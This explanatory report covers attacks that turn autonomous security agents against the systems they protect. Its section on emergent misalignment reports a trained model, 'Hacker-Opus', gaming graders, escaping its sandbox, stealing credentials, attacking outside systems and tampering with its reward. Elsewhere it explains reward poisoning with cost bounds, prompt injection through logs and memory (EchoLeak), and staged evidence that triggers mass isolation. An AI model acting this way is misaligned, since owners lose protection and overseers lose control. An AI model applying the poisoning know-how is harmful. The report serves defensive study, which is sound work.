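# Manipulating the Objectives of Autonomous Defensive Agents

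## What is goal inversion in a security agent?

A defensive agent is software that observes a computer system and chooses actions to protect it. It might cut a machine off from the network, disable a user's account, delete a file, change a setting or close an alert as harmless. Security products have done simple versions of this for decades, following rules that an administrator wrote. Newer ones choose more of their actions themselves and often run unattended, meaning that their actions take effect without a person reviewing and approving each one first.

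Goal inversion is a compromise in which a security agent acts against what it should protect while still pursuing what it treats as its task. An attacker can cause this by corrupting the agent's rewards, evidence or instructions, without switching it off or stealing its credentials. This works because software that can disconnect an infected server can also disconnect a healthy one. The agent's activity log may show only what look like routine defensive actions.

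### What security agents already do without approval

An incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, illustrates the speed involved. By Microsoft's account, a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. At 09:23:20, two detection engines in Microsoft's security software, Defender, raised alerts. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and select a response. By 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts, it had cut the machine off from everything except Defender's own management traffic, without any action by an analyst.

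This kind of isolation covers only workstations for now and expires by itself, and an analyst can lift it early. Defender also isolates a device only on a high-confidence verdict, which Microsoft holds to 99% precision, meaning about 99 in 100 such verdicts are right. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but the figure depends on the mix of cases used to measure it, and an attacker who manufactures convincing evidence changes that mix.

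Customers can choose how much Defender does alone. For device groups, Microsoft recommends the setting "Full - remediate threats automatically", but even the "Semi" setting lets attack disruption, the feature that isolated the QNET machine, run without manual approval. A newer part of attack disruption, predictive shielding, forecasts where an intruder will go next and tightens settings there in near real time.

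Other vendors give their agents different degrees of autonomy. AgileBlue (2026) advertises agents that decide whether a threat is real and start fixing it without waiting for a person. SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* describes autonomous investigations that use models including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, while the customer decides how much of the response needs a human. (A SOC is a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's alerts.) Splunk's *From AI Assistance to Agentic Action* introduces a product in which people still approve high-impact actions.

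These claims come from vendors describing their own products, and customers seem more cautious than the advertising suggests. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, also a vendor's page, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Among teams using AI in their SOC, 57% still had a person review every verdict, and only 30% let the AI carry out even low-risk actions by itself.

This seems to conflict with Defender isolating machines in two minutes, but part of the explanation may be that people don't think of their older tools as AI agents. Endpoint detection and response products watch individual computers for signs of intrusion. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security firm Horizon3.ai, say the leading ones have moved from rules that operators configure to autonomous components that work alongside those rules and increasingly replace them. A team could insist on checking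 every verdict of its new AI analyst while the endpoint software it bought years ago disconnects laptops unsupervised.

According to Microsoft, Defender correlates detections and acts once its confidence is high enough. Most research on manipulating an agent's objective instead covers agents that learn from numerical rewards and language-model agents that follow a written task. The objective is in quite different places in these designs, so an attacker has to reach different things to change it.

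### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn higher numerical rewards over time. Learning by trial and error on a live company network would be risky, so researchers train defensive agents in simulators called cyber gyms. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, start with about the smallest network possible, which is a convenient example for defining terms.

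There are two machines in a line, a workstation where the attacker gets in and a server behind it. At each step the attacker strikes with probability 0.9, and a strike always takes the next machine in the line. Then the defender responds. An episode lasts 100 steps.

- The **state** is the condition of the network, meaning which of the two machines the attacker holds. The agent receives an observation of the state, which can be incomplete or wrong.
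- An **action** is one of the things the defender can do. It can "scan", which in this simplified version changes nothing, or "restore" one machine to a clean condition.
- The **reward** is the number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. One rule that Bates and colleagues tested pays +1 if the attacker holds no machine at the end of the step, and nothing otherwise.
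- A **policy**, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. "If a machine is compromised, restore it; otherwise scan" is a policy. So is "always scan".
- The **expected long-term reward** of a policy is the average total it would earn over many episodes: J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

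With γ = 1, all 100 steps count equally. Under the restoring policy, the attacker takes at most one machine per step and the defender cleans it before the step ends, so every step earns a reward of 1 and J is 100. Under "always scan", the reward continues only until the first strike. The chance that no strike has happened is 0.1 after one step, 0.01 after two, and so on, so J is about 0.11. Training searches for policies with higher J, so it ends up near the restoring policy. The process uses only J and doesn't refer to safety or to what the server is for.

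The score can miss compromises even when nobody tampers with it. In nine steps out of ten, the restoring policy lets the attacker briefly hold a machine before the defender takes it back, yet it still scores a perfect 100. Bates and colleagues point out that standard cyber gyms miss these brief compromises because they compute the reward from the end of the step. They propose scoring agents on the number of compromised machines during the step or at its end, whichever is larger. In their example, the standard method counts two compromised machines when there were actually three.

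Real experiments get much bigger than this. CAGE 2, a popular simulated company network that Bates and colleagues also used, has 13 machines, a 52-bit observation and 145 possible actions. At that size the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell what it will do by inspecting it.

### Agents whose objective is text

A language-model agent has no reward to maximize while it works. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes the usual design. A language model plans the steps, a memory stores earlier steps and sometimes earlier sessions, and tools let the model act, for instance by running code or calling another program. Reinforcement learning still helps train such models, but the model plans by reasoning over text.

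The objective is also text. As Snyk's *Agent goal hijack* explains, a developer typically writes the goal into a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) or a configuration file. When the agent runs, the software joins that goal to the user's request, retrieved documents, tool outputs and history, and passes it all to the model as plain text. For a security agent, the goal might be "investigate each alert and contain confirmed threats", and success might mean that the alert stops firing. A log entry that a stranger caused might appear a few lines below the goal. The model has no reliable built-in way to tell instructions from data, and OWASP traces the manipulation of agents' goals to this lack of separation.

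A written objective is easier to disturb than a learned one, though the change is often less lasting. To change a trained policy's objective, someone has to alter its training. A language-model agent reads its task again on every run, so one misleading document can redirect it immediately, but the effect may be gone on the next run unless the agent has saved something to memory.

### A term that has not settled

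"Goal inversion" isn't standard vocabulary. Several overlapping terms cover parts of the same ground, and it helps to know which part each one covers.

Reward poisoning means altering the rewards an agent learns from, so that it learns a worse policy or one the attacker chose. Prompt injection means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Either method can result in goal inversion, but many prompt injections have nothing to do with defense, and reward poisoning often just makes an agent worse at its task.

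Reward hacking looks like goal inversion from the outside but needs no attacker. The agent scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. A defender rewarded for a short alert queue might learn to dismiss alerts. Researchers use the term adversarial reward-hacking for attacks that combine the two. The attacker plants a plausible but false diagnosis along with a harmful repair, which then looks like the best way to do the job. An attack on agents that run IT operations has used this approach.

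The nearest official category to goal inversion is "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01), the first of the ten risks for agentic applications that OWASP (2025) published in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), written by one of that project's leaders, describes it as an agent being steered toward "someone else's objectives" by goals that attackers hide in emails, PDFs or the output of other agents. Both that book and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) use the standard example, EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In a variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker emails hidden instructions to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarize the thread, Copilot instead sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker.

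Goal hijack is broader than goal inversion because the hijacked agent can be an office assistant with nothing to protect. It is also narrower because its definition concerns natural-language input, which excludes a learning agent with poisoned rewards. The OWASP example that best fits goal inversion is under a different heading, ASI08, "Cascading Failures". In that example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, either through its own error or because someone injected an alert. Other defense agents accept the alert as authoritative, run their automated playbooks and isolate the organization's own network.

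OWASP's threat guide describes the opposite failure under memory poisoning. An attacker gradually alters the memory of an AI security system until the system classifies malicious activity as normal. This defender does nothing, rather than far too much, but the owner still loses. OWASP wrote both scenarios to illustrate a risk, whereas EchoLeak was a working exploit.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a May 2026 research paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, provides a term for the overreacting case. Its title refers to attacks that deliberately trigger high-confidence detections so that the defensive system itself disables the company's access. AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* presents a proof of concept that turns popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against the user who employs them for defense.

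### Worse, steered or reversed

Goal inversion is usually less dramatic than its name suggests, though sometimes the agent does end up pursuing the opposite of its original goal. The two-machine network shows the difference.

If an attacker makes both machines always report themselves clean, every step gives a reward of +1 whatever the defender does. Restoring and scanning both total 100, so training doesn't favor either one. The resulting agent will probably defend badly, but the attack doesn't steer it toward any particular behavior.

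Suppose the attacker wants to cause one specific behavior, such as making the defender restore the server whenever a certain harmless pattern appears in the traffic. Restoring a healthy server can take it offline and lose recent work. The attacker needs to corrupt only what the defender learns or observes around that pattern. The defender behaves well everywhere else, so its average score barely changes. This is arguably worse for the owner than general incompetence, because the problem won't show up in the usual performance figures.

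Full reversal requires the attacker to do more, such as flip the sign of the reward so that each step with both machines clean scores −1. The restoring policy then scores −100, and "always scan" scores about −0.11, the highest score available. The same learning algorithm, working correctly, now produces a defender that never restores anything, because the agent ranks every policy by −J instead of J.

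Most of the evidence concerns agents that perform worse after an attack or that an attacker steers to a chosen action. Studies of reward poisoning typically measure how far performance falls, or how little tampering it takes to install a policy the attacker chose. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021), a survey of learning-based cyber defense, concludes that an attacker can trick a learning agent into a "nefarious policy" with very little effort, but that policy needn't be the opposite of what the owner wants. Attacks on language-model agents mostly aim to cause a single harmful act.

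The same is true of deployed products. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Enriquez got Defender to disable all 18 accounts in a test network, including the local domain administrator's. Defender's objective was still to shut out accounts that looked compromised, but the evidence was staged. "Inversion" therefore describes the effect on the owner better than the effect on the software. That is little comfort, since an attacker who can get the right machine isolated at the right moment has little need to reverse the objective completely.

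### Where an attacker can get in

Huang and colleagues list three signals between a learning agent and its surroundings that an attacker can falsify: rewards, observations and action commands. Tampering with commands is a real problem that they found few researchers had studied, but it isn't goal inversion, because the agent still chooses correctly even though something else happens. With language-model agents, attackers can also target the memory and the text of the task. Rewards, observations, memory and task text are therefore the four routes to an agent's objective.

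| Route | What the attacker alters | With privileged access | With only the ability to send something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | What the agent is to do, or what counts as success | Edit the system prompt or configuration | Put instruction-like text or a false diagnosis where the agent will read it |
| Feedback and memory | Ratings, past cases and notes that shape later decisions | Write to the memory store | Send text that the agent reads and then saves, or false ratings if the agent accepts them from users |
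| Observations | The evidence behind a verdict or a reward | Control a monitored machine, a sensor or the log pipeline | Generate real traffic that looks like an attack, or that hides one |
| Stored rewards | The numbers a learning agent trains on | Write to the training system or its saved experience | Usually nothing, unless outsiders' feedback becomes reward |

The last column matters most for judging how worried to be. Security agents have to read material that hostile strangers produce. Web servers commonly log the address a visitor requests, even if the page doesn't exist, and many systems record the username from a failed login. The sender chooses that text, so someone with no account or password can put words in front of a language-model agent that later reads the log. Whether the model follows any instructions in that text varies a lot between models and setups.

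Memory can turn a brief intrusion into a lasting one. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still affected its answers weeks later. Developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model, which Sotiropoulos notes moves the risks of retraining from a controlled process into the running product. An attacker who once needed access to the training data may now only need to get a sentence into the agent's memory.

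Some ways of falsifying observations are much harder than others. Rewriting a sensor's reports requires control of the sensor or the machine it runs on. Staging suspicious behavior is easier. Enriquez's test falls somewhere between the two, since it imitated an intruder operating several accounts inside the network. An attacker would need that foothold first, but wouldn't need access to Defender.

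Stored rewards are the hardest for an outsider to reach. Huang and colleagues divide the life of a learning defender into training, testing and execution. If its owner freezes the policy after testing, the agent stops learning from rewards, so poisoned rewards can no longer affect it, though false observations can still fool it. The agent becomes vulnerable to poisoned rewards again if it keeps learning in service. That ability to keep learning is part of the appeal of reinforcement learning for defense, because attackers change their methods and a frozen policy can't adapt. The risk to such an agent depends on how many rewards an attacker would have to change, and by how much.

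## How much reward tampering redirects a learning agent?

An attacker may have to change more than half of a learning agent's rewards to redirect it, or just one, depending on what the attacker can write.

### One infected machine

A defender in training repeatedly encounters an infected host. Isolating it earns a reward of +0.8 and ignoring it earns −0.6. The defender tries both actions many times, averages the rewards for each and then prefers the action with the higher average. The example assumes, for simplicity, that its choice doesn't affect later steps.

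| What the attacker does | Average for isolating | Average for ignoring | Ignoring looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the sign of a random share p of all rewards | 0.8(1 − 2p) | −0.6(1 − 2p) | p is above 50% |
| Replaces a share q of the isolation rewards with −10 | 0.8 − 10.8q | −0.6 | q is above about 13% |
| Does the same, but the training software clips rewards to between −1 and 1 | 0.8 − 1.8q | −0.6 | q is above about 78% |

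Random flips are weak because they pull both averages toward zero together. With p at 30%, isolating still averages 0.32 and ignoring −0.24. The gap has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.56, so a small sample could mislead the defender, but more data would correct the mistake. Once p passes one half, more data only makes the defender surer of the wrong answer. (The next section covers experiments that flipped rewards for simulated network defenders.)

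The targeted attack lowers only the average reward for isolation, and it uses a much more extreme value, −10. Replacing every isolation reward with −10 would lower the average by 10.8. The attacker needs a drop of only 1.4, so replacing 1.4/10.8, or about 13%, of the rewards is enough. Clipping turns each −10 into −1, which raises the required share to 1.4/1.8, or about 78%. If rewards have no limit, a single extreme reading can be enough. Among 100 isolation rewards, one false reading of −140 brings the average below −0.6.

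These last figures are shares of the isolation rewards, not of all the data. If the defender isolated the host in only one of every twenty training records, 13% of those records would be about 0.65% of the dataset. An attacker can therefore poison rarely tried actions by changing only a small share of the data, and for a security agent these actions may include the most drastic ones.

Clipping also misses tampering that keeps rewards within its limits. An attacker who can alter every record could lower each reward for isolating by slightly more than 0.7 and raise each reward for ignoring by the same amount. All the altered rewards would then be close to 0.1, well inside the limits, and the defender would prefer to ignore the infection.

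### Finding the smallest change

An attacker can thus make a few big changes or many small ones. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, turned this choice into an optimization problem. Their agent learns from a stored dataset in which each record holds a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The attacker can rewrite the rewards and nothing else. If r⁰ stands for the original rewards, r for the altered ones and π† for the policy the attacker wants, the problem is:

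minimize ‖r − r⁰‖_α, subject to π† being the only optimal policy for an agent that learns from r.

The number α determines how to measure the size of the change. With α = 1, the size is the sum of all the changes, which favors altering few records. With α = 2, it is ordinary distance, and with α = ∞, it is the largest single change.

Most actions affect what happens later, so comparing immediate rewards isn't enough. Researchers instead compare Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally from then on:

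Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the average reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor introduced earlier. A policy is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The attacker therefore needs

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

for every situation s and every other action a, where ε is a small positive margin. For an agent that keeps a simple table of averages, this is a convex problem, so standard software can find the cheapest attack.

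Ma and colleagues prove that for any policy the attacker wants, some set of rewards will produce it. They assign a Q-value of ε to the attacker's preferred action in each situation and 0 to every other action, then work backward through the equation for Q to find the rewards that would produce those values. These are (1 − γ)ε for the preferred actions and −γε for the rest, or 0.1 and −0.9 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Anyone who can write to the whole reward column can therefore install any policy without using an out-of-range number.

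The cost of the cheapest attack lies between two bounds:

½(1 − γ) · D · m^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · D · T^(1/α)

D is the largest amount by which the action the attacker wants falls short of the best alternative in the clean data, measured in Q-values, plus the margin ε. T is the number of records, and m is the number of records for the rarest combination of situation and action. For the infected host, D is about 1.4, and γ can be 0 because later steps don't matter. With α = ∞, both bounds come to 0.7, the same shift as before. An attacker can calculate D from the clean data and so estimate how much tampering is needed before attempting any.

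In the experiments, small changes to the rewards were often enough. Forcing an agent in a grid of cells onto a worse route took a change of size 2.64, about 12% of the size of the original rewards (21.61). Sending another agent to a different goal took a change of about 3%. A simulated vehicle that learned from 400 records drove to the attacker's destination after a change of less than 1%. These percentages are a poor guide to other tasks, because the change needed depends on how good the attacker's policy already was. The vehicle's false destination, for instance, was only one unit away from the true one.

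The size of a change is also a poor sign of whether it is malicious. In the smallest test, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 or move for a reward of 0. The attack swaps these rewards, so the agent always moves. Ma and colleagues compare this with reward shaping, a legitimate technique that adjusts rewards to speed up learning. Shaping lowers every reward by 1. Both methods change the reward in all four records by exactly 1, but only the attack changes the best policy. A monitor that measured only the size of the changes could not distinguish the two.

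### Tampering while the agent learns

All this assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset and knows the learning algorithm. A defender that keeps learning while deployed receives its rewards one at a time, so an attacker has to alter them as they arrive. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry slightly toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. The attacker can add anything between −Δ and +Δ to each reward.

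If Δ is small enough, the attack is certain to fail. In the long run, tampering can push a Q-value off by at most Δ/(1 − γ), because an error of Δ at every future step adds up to that total. Suppose g is the smallest gap in Q-values between the best action and the runner-up in any situation. The agent eventually learns the correct policy as long as

Δ < (1 − γ) · g / 2.

There is also a level above which the attacker can always succeed. If G is the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome, then

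Δ > (1 + γ) · G / 2

is enough to enforce the attacker's policy in all but a finite number of steps.

For the infected host with γ = 0, both thresholds are 0.7, so the theory covers every case except the exact boundary. It covers much less for an agent that plans further ahead. If γ is 0.9 and the gap in Q-values is still 1.4, the agent is safe below 0.07 and the attacker can win above 1.33, but neither guarantee applies in between.

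An attack that eventually succeeds may still be too slow to be useful. If the attacker always adds the same amount to the reward for the same action in the same situation, they have to wait for the agent to reach the situations that matter by chance, and in bad cases the wait grows exponentially with the number of situations. Zhang and colleagues designed a faster attack, in which the attacker watches the agent's Q-table and uses false rewards to lead the agent to each target situation in turn, starting with the farthest. The time needed then grows only polynomially, provided that the attacker can make larger changes to the reward and has few target situations.

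The limit on targets isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker who wants one server isolated at one moment. Needing live access to the agent's Q-table is a much bigger obstacle, but later attacks require less inside knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack that requires no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. It provably comes close to the best white-box attack, which assumes full inside knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked neural-network agents, also without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm. They corrupted the rewards in only a small fraction of training steps, and several widely used algorithms learned poor policies on simulated control tasks. However, making an agent perform poorly is easier than making it follow a chosen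 policy.

All of these attackers can write rewards. Outsiders can do so only if the agent uses their feedback as reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

### When poisoning cannot stay cheap

The proof that an attacker can install any policy sets no limit on how much the attacker may change the rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study which policies an attacker can enforce with little tampering. They require the total change to the rewards over T training episodes to grow more slowly than T, so that the average change per episode falls toward zero. The agent must also follow the attacker's policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

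Their answer covers linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a task, consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations. In a linear one, a list of d numbers called features, written φ(s, a), describes each pair of situation s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. The weights θ can differ between steps of an episode.

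To test whether an attack is possible, one looks for false weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible under these conditions:

- In every situation that the attacker's policy reaches, its action has a Q-value at least ε higher than any other action's, computed with the false weights.
- In those same situations, the false weights give the attacker's action its genuine reward: φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ.
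- At each step, the length of the list of false weights is at most √d.

A cheap attack exists if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero.

The condition about genuine rewards limits how much tampering the attack needs. The attacker leaves rewards alone when the agent does what the attacker wants, and falsifies them only when the agent does something else. The theorem assumes a "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. Such a learner tries the alternatives less and less often, so its ability to learn reduces how often the attacker has to falsify rewards.

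A variant of the infected host example shows how the condition can fail. The agent makes one decision per episode, earning 0.8 for isolating the host and 0.4 for ignoring the infection, both within the linear model's range of 0 to 1 for genuine rewards. The attacker wants the agent to ignore the infection. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can set the false weight for isolating to 0 and leave the weight for ignoring at 0.4. The margin is then 0.4, and the attacker can succeed with little tampering.

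Now suppose that the agent describes both actions with one shared feature, which equals 1 for isolating and 0.5 for ignoring. A single weight of 0.8 produces both genuine rewards, 0.8 for isolating and 0.4 for ignoring. If the attacker leaves the reward for ignoring untouched, the weight must be 0.8, so the best margin is −0.4 and the attack fails. The attacker could still succeed by reporting a negative reward for ignoring, because a negative weight makes isolating look even worse. However, this would require changing the reward by more than 0.4 in every episode for as long as the attack lasted.

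Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such cases intrinsically robust, but the term is broader than their theorem. They prove only that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, can resist attacks that use little tampering when the margin is negative. A different algorithm in the same environment might still be easy to poison. The theorem also assumes an attacker who knows the environment and wants one specific policy. Their version for attackers without that knowledge needs extra conditions, and when it finds no attack, a different method might still find one.

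Few real tasks are linear, so the researchers trained software to learn linear features for three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. They then tested whether the margin predicted the outcome of actual attacks, using 100 environments of each type and up to 20,000 episodes in each. The agent ended up with the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases in environments rated vulnerable, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases in those rated robust.

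The prediction is good, although about one in ten of the "robust" environments were still attacked successfully. A bigger problem is that the learned features differed between training runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee may not carry over to the original nonlinear task, yet in their conclusion they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" for applied systems. At most, it would protect one trained version of a defender, and the owner would have to repeat the test after retraining.

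### When more data cannot reveal the tampering

These guarantees depend on limits to what the attacker can change or spend. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when there may be no such limits. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent sees only an observed reward, R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where the function C_s describes what the channel does to rewards in that state. An attacker, a bug or a faulty sensor might corrupt the reward. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

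Suppose a defender observes a reward of 0.9 after isolating a host and 0.2 after ignoring it. The reward channel may be accurate, or it may report one minus the true reward, in which case the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.8. The defender sees the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it isolates the host 100 times, its true rewards total 90 if the channel is accurate and 10 if it is reversed. Over 100 decisions, the two totals for any policy add up to 100, so a policy that does better in one case does worse in the other by the same amount.

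Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that if every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Further training doesn't help, because the rewards don't contain the information the agent lacks.

A learning agent can still fail badly when it knows its rewards may be corrupted, treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. Even in an easy environment with only two corrupt states, it can do almost as badly as possible because it can't tell which states those are. When 100 states might be corrupt, it can lose 99% of the reward it could have had.

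Knowledge from outside the reward channel helps protect an agent from reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for cases where an agent can learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. If the designers can also guarantee that at most q states are corrupt, the agent can recover the true rewards as long as it can check each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case it takes a majority vote. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't have decoupled feedback, because it learns a state's reward only by being there.

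A defender that judges a machine's health from that machine's own reports has much the same problem. Three separate sensors could outvote a single compromised one, but not if the attacker controls the pipeline that carries all three sensors' readings. The guarantee therefore depends on the limit on how much an attacker can corrupt.

An agent without extra viewpoints can still gain some protection by optimizing less hard. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among states with high observed rewards, instead of seeking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its average loss is at most about 6%. This result also assumes that the agent can stay in any state, which is rarely true, and the researchers describe their more general version as unsuitable for practical use.

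They considered assuming instead that observed rewards always stay within a fixed distance of the true ones. They rejected this because all of their examples violate it, since a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward near zero. The safe threshold for Q-learning depends on that same assumption, so it protects a defender only if something outside the learning algorithm limits how far each observed reward can move from its true value.

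### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, a code change at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways that people preferred. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning was meant to push the language model toward higher predicted scores.

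Flipping the sign of the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to stop the model from drifting too far from natural language. With both signs wrong, the model still wrote natural text while it optimized for the opposite of what people had asked for. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

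The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that letting any rater halt the training, much as any Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to stop the line, could have prevented it.

This bug in a text generator shows that an agent can keep its skills when its objective is reversed, though it is no evidence that attackers can do the same to a security product. Low ratings for explicit text should have trained the model to avoid it, but with the sign reversed they trained the model to produce it. A defensive agent with the same bug could likewise use accurate information about which machines matter most to choose what to damage.

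### Does learning to cheat spread?

So far, the agents have learned only the bad behavior that the corrupted rewards reinforced. Some researchers worry that a model that learns to exploit flawed rewards may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. If that happens reliably, an attacker might only need to slip some easily cheated tasks into the training, without specifying a harmful policy.

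In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this kind of spread in language models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and repeat it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The Anthropic team gave models information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents. It then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked. Models that discovered the cheats went on to behave badly in unrelated tests.

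The replication by Golechha and colleagues reproduced the cheating but only some of its spread. It used four models from two open families, Olmo and GPT-OSS, and coding tasks with three built-in loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. When the models learned about the loopholes only from training documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

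Wider misbehavior was inconsistent. The most misaligned models from the prompted runs misbehaved about 4% to 6% of the time, averaged across tests. One small Olmo model that had learned from documents averaged 12.8%, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time in one test, "Frame Colleague". That increase is hard to interpret because a matched model trained with the loopholes closed also began to misbehave slightly more. In runs that combined the prompt with the documents, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly better behaved.

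A larger experiment found much more severe effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its sandbox (the environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It attacked some of those systems even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

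That comparison shows that the training caused the change, but it can't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of so much extra reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues controlled for this more directly by also training models with the loopholes closed. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents in which AI models attacked systems without authorization. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its own assessment of cybersecurity incidents.

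Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy whatever was grading it, but it did not turn against its developers in general. It seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader, which helps explain why Qi and colleagues consider its misalignment very difficult to detect with ordinary behavioral tests. OpenAI calls models reward-seeking when they act on what they believe a grader will reward, and reports that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader wants.

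None of these models was trained to defend networks. But a security agent often works toward something that resembles a grader, such as a check that an alert has stopped firing. If training had taught the agent to satisfy graders by any means, an attacker who could influence that check could steer the agent without tampering with its rewards.

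## What happened when simulated network defenders were attacked?

A learning network defender's reward is usually calculated from reports of which machines are infected, so an attacker who can falsify those reports can change the reward without editing the reward rule or the stored numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) tested both false reports and direct reward tampering on the same simulated defenders, and the false reports did far more damage.

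### Two false readings at a time

The simulated network had 32 machines, or nodes, and 48 links. It was software-defined, meaning that one central program, the controller, could monitor and reconfigure all of it. The defender worked through this controller. At each step, the defender received 80 bits, one for each node (infected or clean) and one for each link (on or off). It then chose one of 68 actions: isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, migrate the critical server using one of three options, or do nothing.

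The attacker began with three infected nodes and had to take every node along a path to reach the critical server. The defender had to protect that server and keep as many clean nodes as possible connected to it. The defender's detector caught 90% of infections and raised no false alarms until the researchers started tampering.

Han and colleagues trained defenders with two algorithms. Double Deep Q-Networks (DDQN) is a neural-network version of the Q-learning described earlier. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) learns a probability for each action, using several copies of the agent that explore in parallel. Without tampering, both defenders learned to protect the server by isolating four nodes, though not the same four. The DDQN defender preserved 21 nodes and the A3C defender 20.

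The first attack flipped the signs of up to 5% of the rewards. Whenever the defender drew a batch of past experiences to learn from, the attacker chose the flips that would most increase the defender's prediction error. The error went up and learning slowed, sometimes a lot, but the defender still found the best actions.

This result is consistent with the theory in the previous section, where small changes to rewards could install a policy of the attacker's choice, because this attacker was trying to make the predictions worse rather than make one particular wrong action look best. The experiment shows that this kind of reward tampering is weak at 5%, but other kinds may not be. It also gave the attacker write access to the training batches and knowledge of the model's loss gradients, and somebody with that much access could probably just replace the policy.

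The second attack falsified two readings after each step, so that one clean node looked infected and one infected node looked clean. To choose which readings to falsify, the attacker tried each node and kept the changes that most lowered the defender's preference for the action it would otherwise take next. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

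The attacker could pick different nodes for its two readings at each step, so over a whole episode it had to be able to falsify readings across a large part of the network. Han and colleagues considered this unrealistic and tested more limited attackers, repeating each set of experiments 15 to 25 times.

| Attack on the readings | Access the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any nodes, white-box | Read the model during training; falsify any node's reading | 3.3 nodes preserved (DDQN), 4.9 (A3C) |
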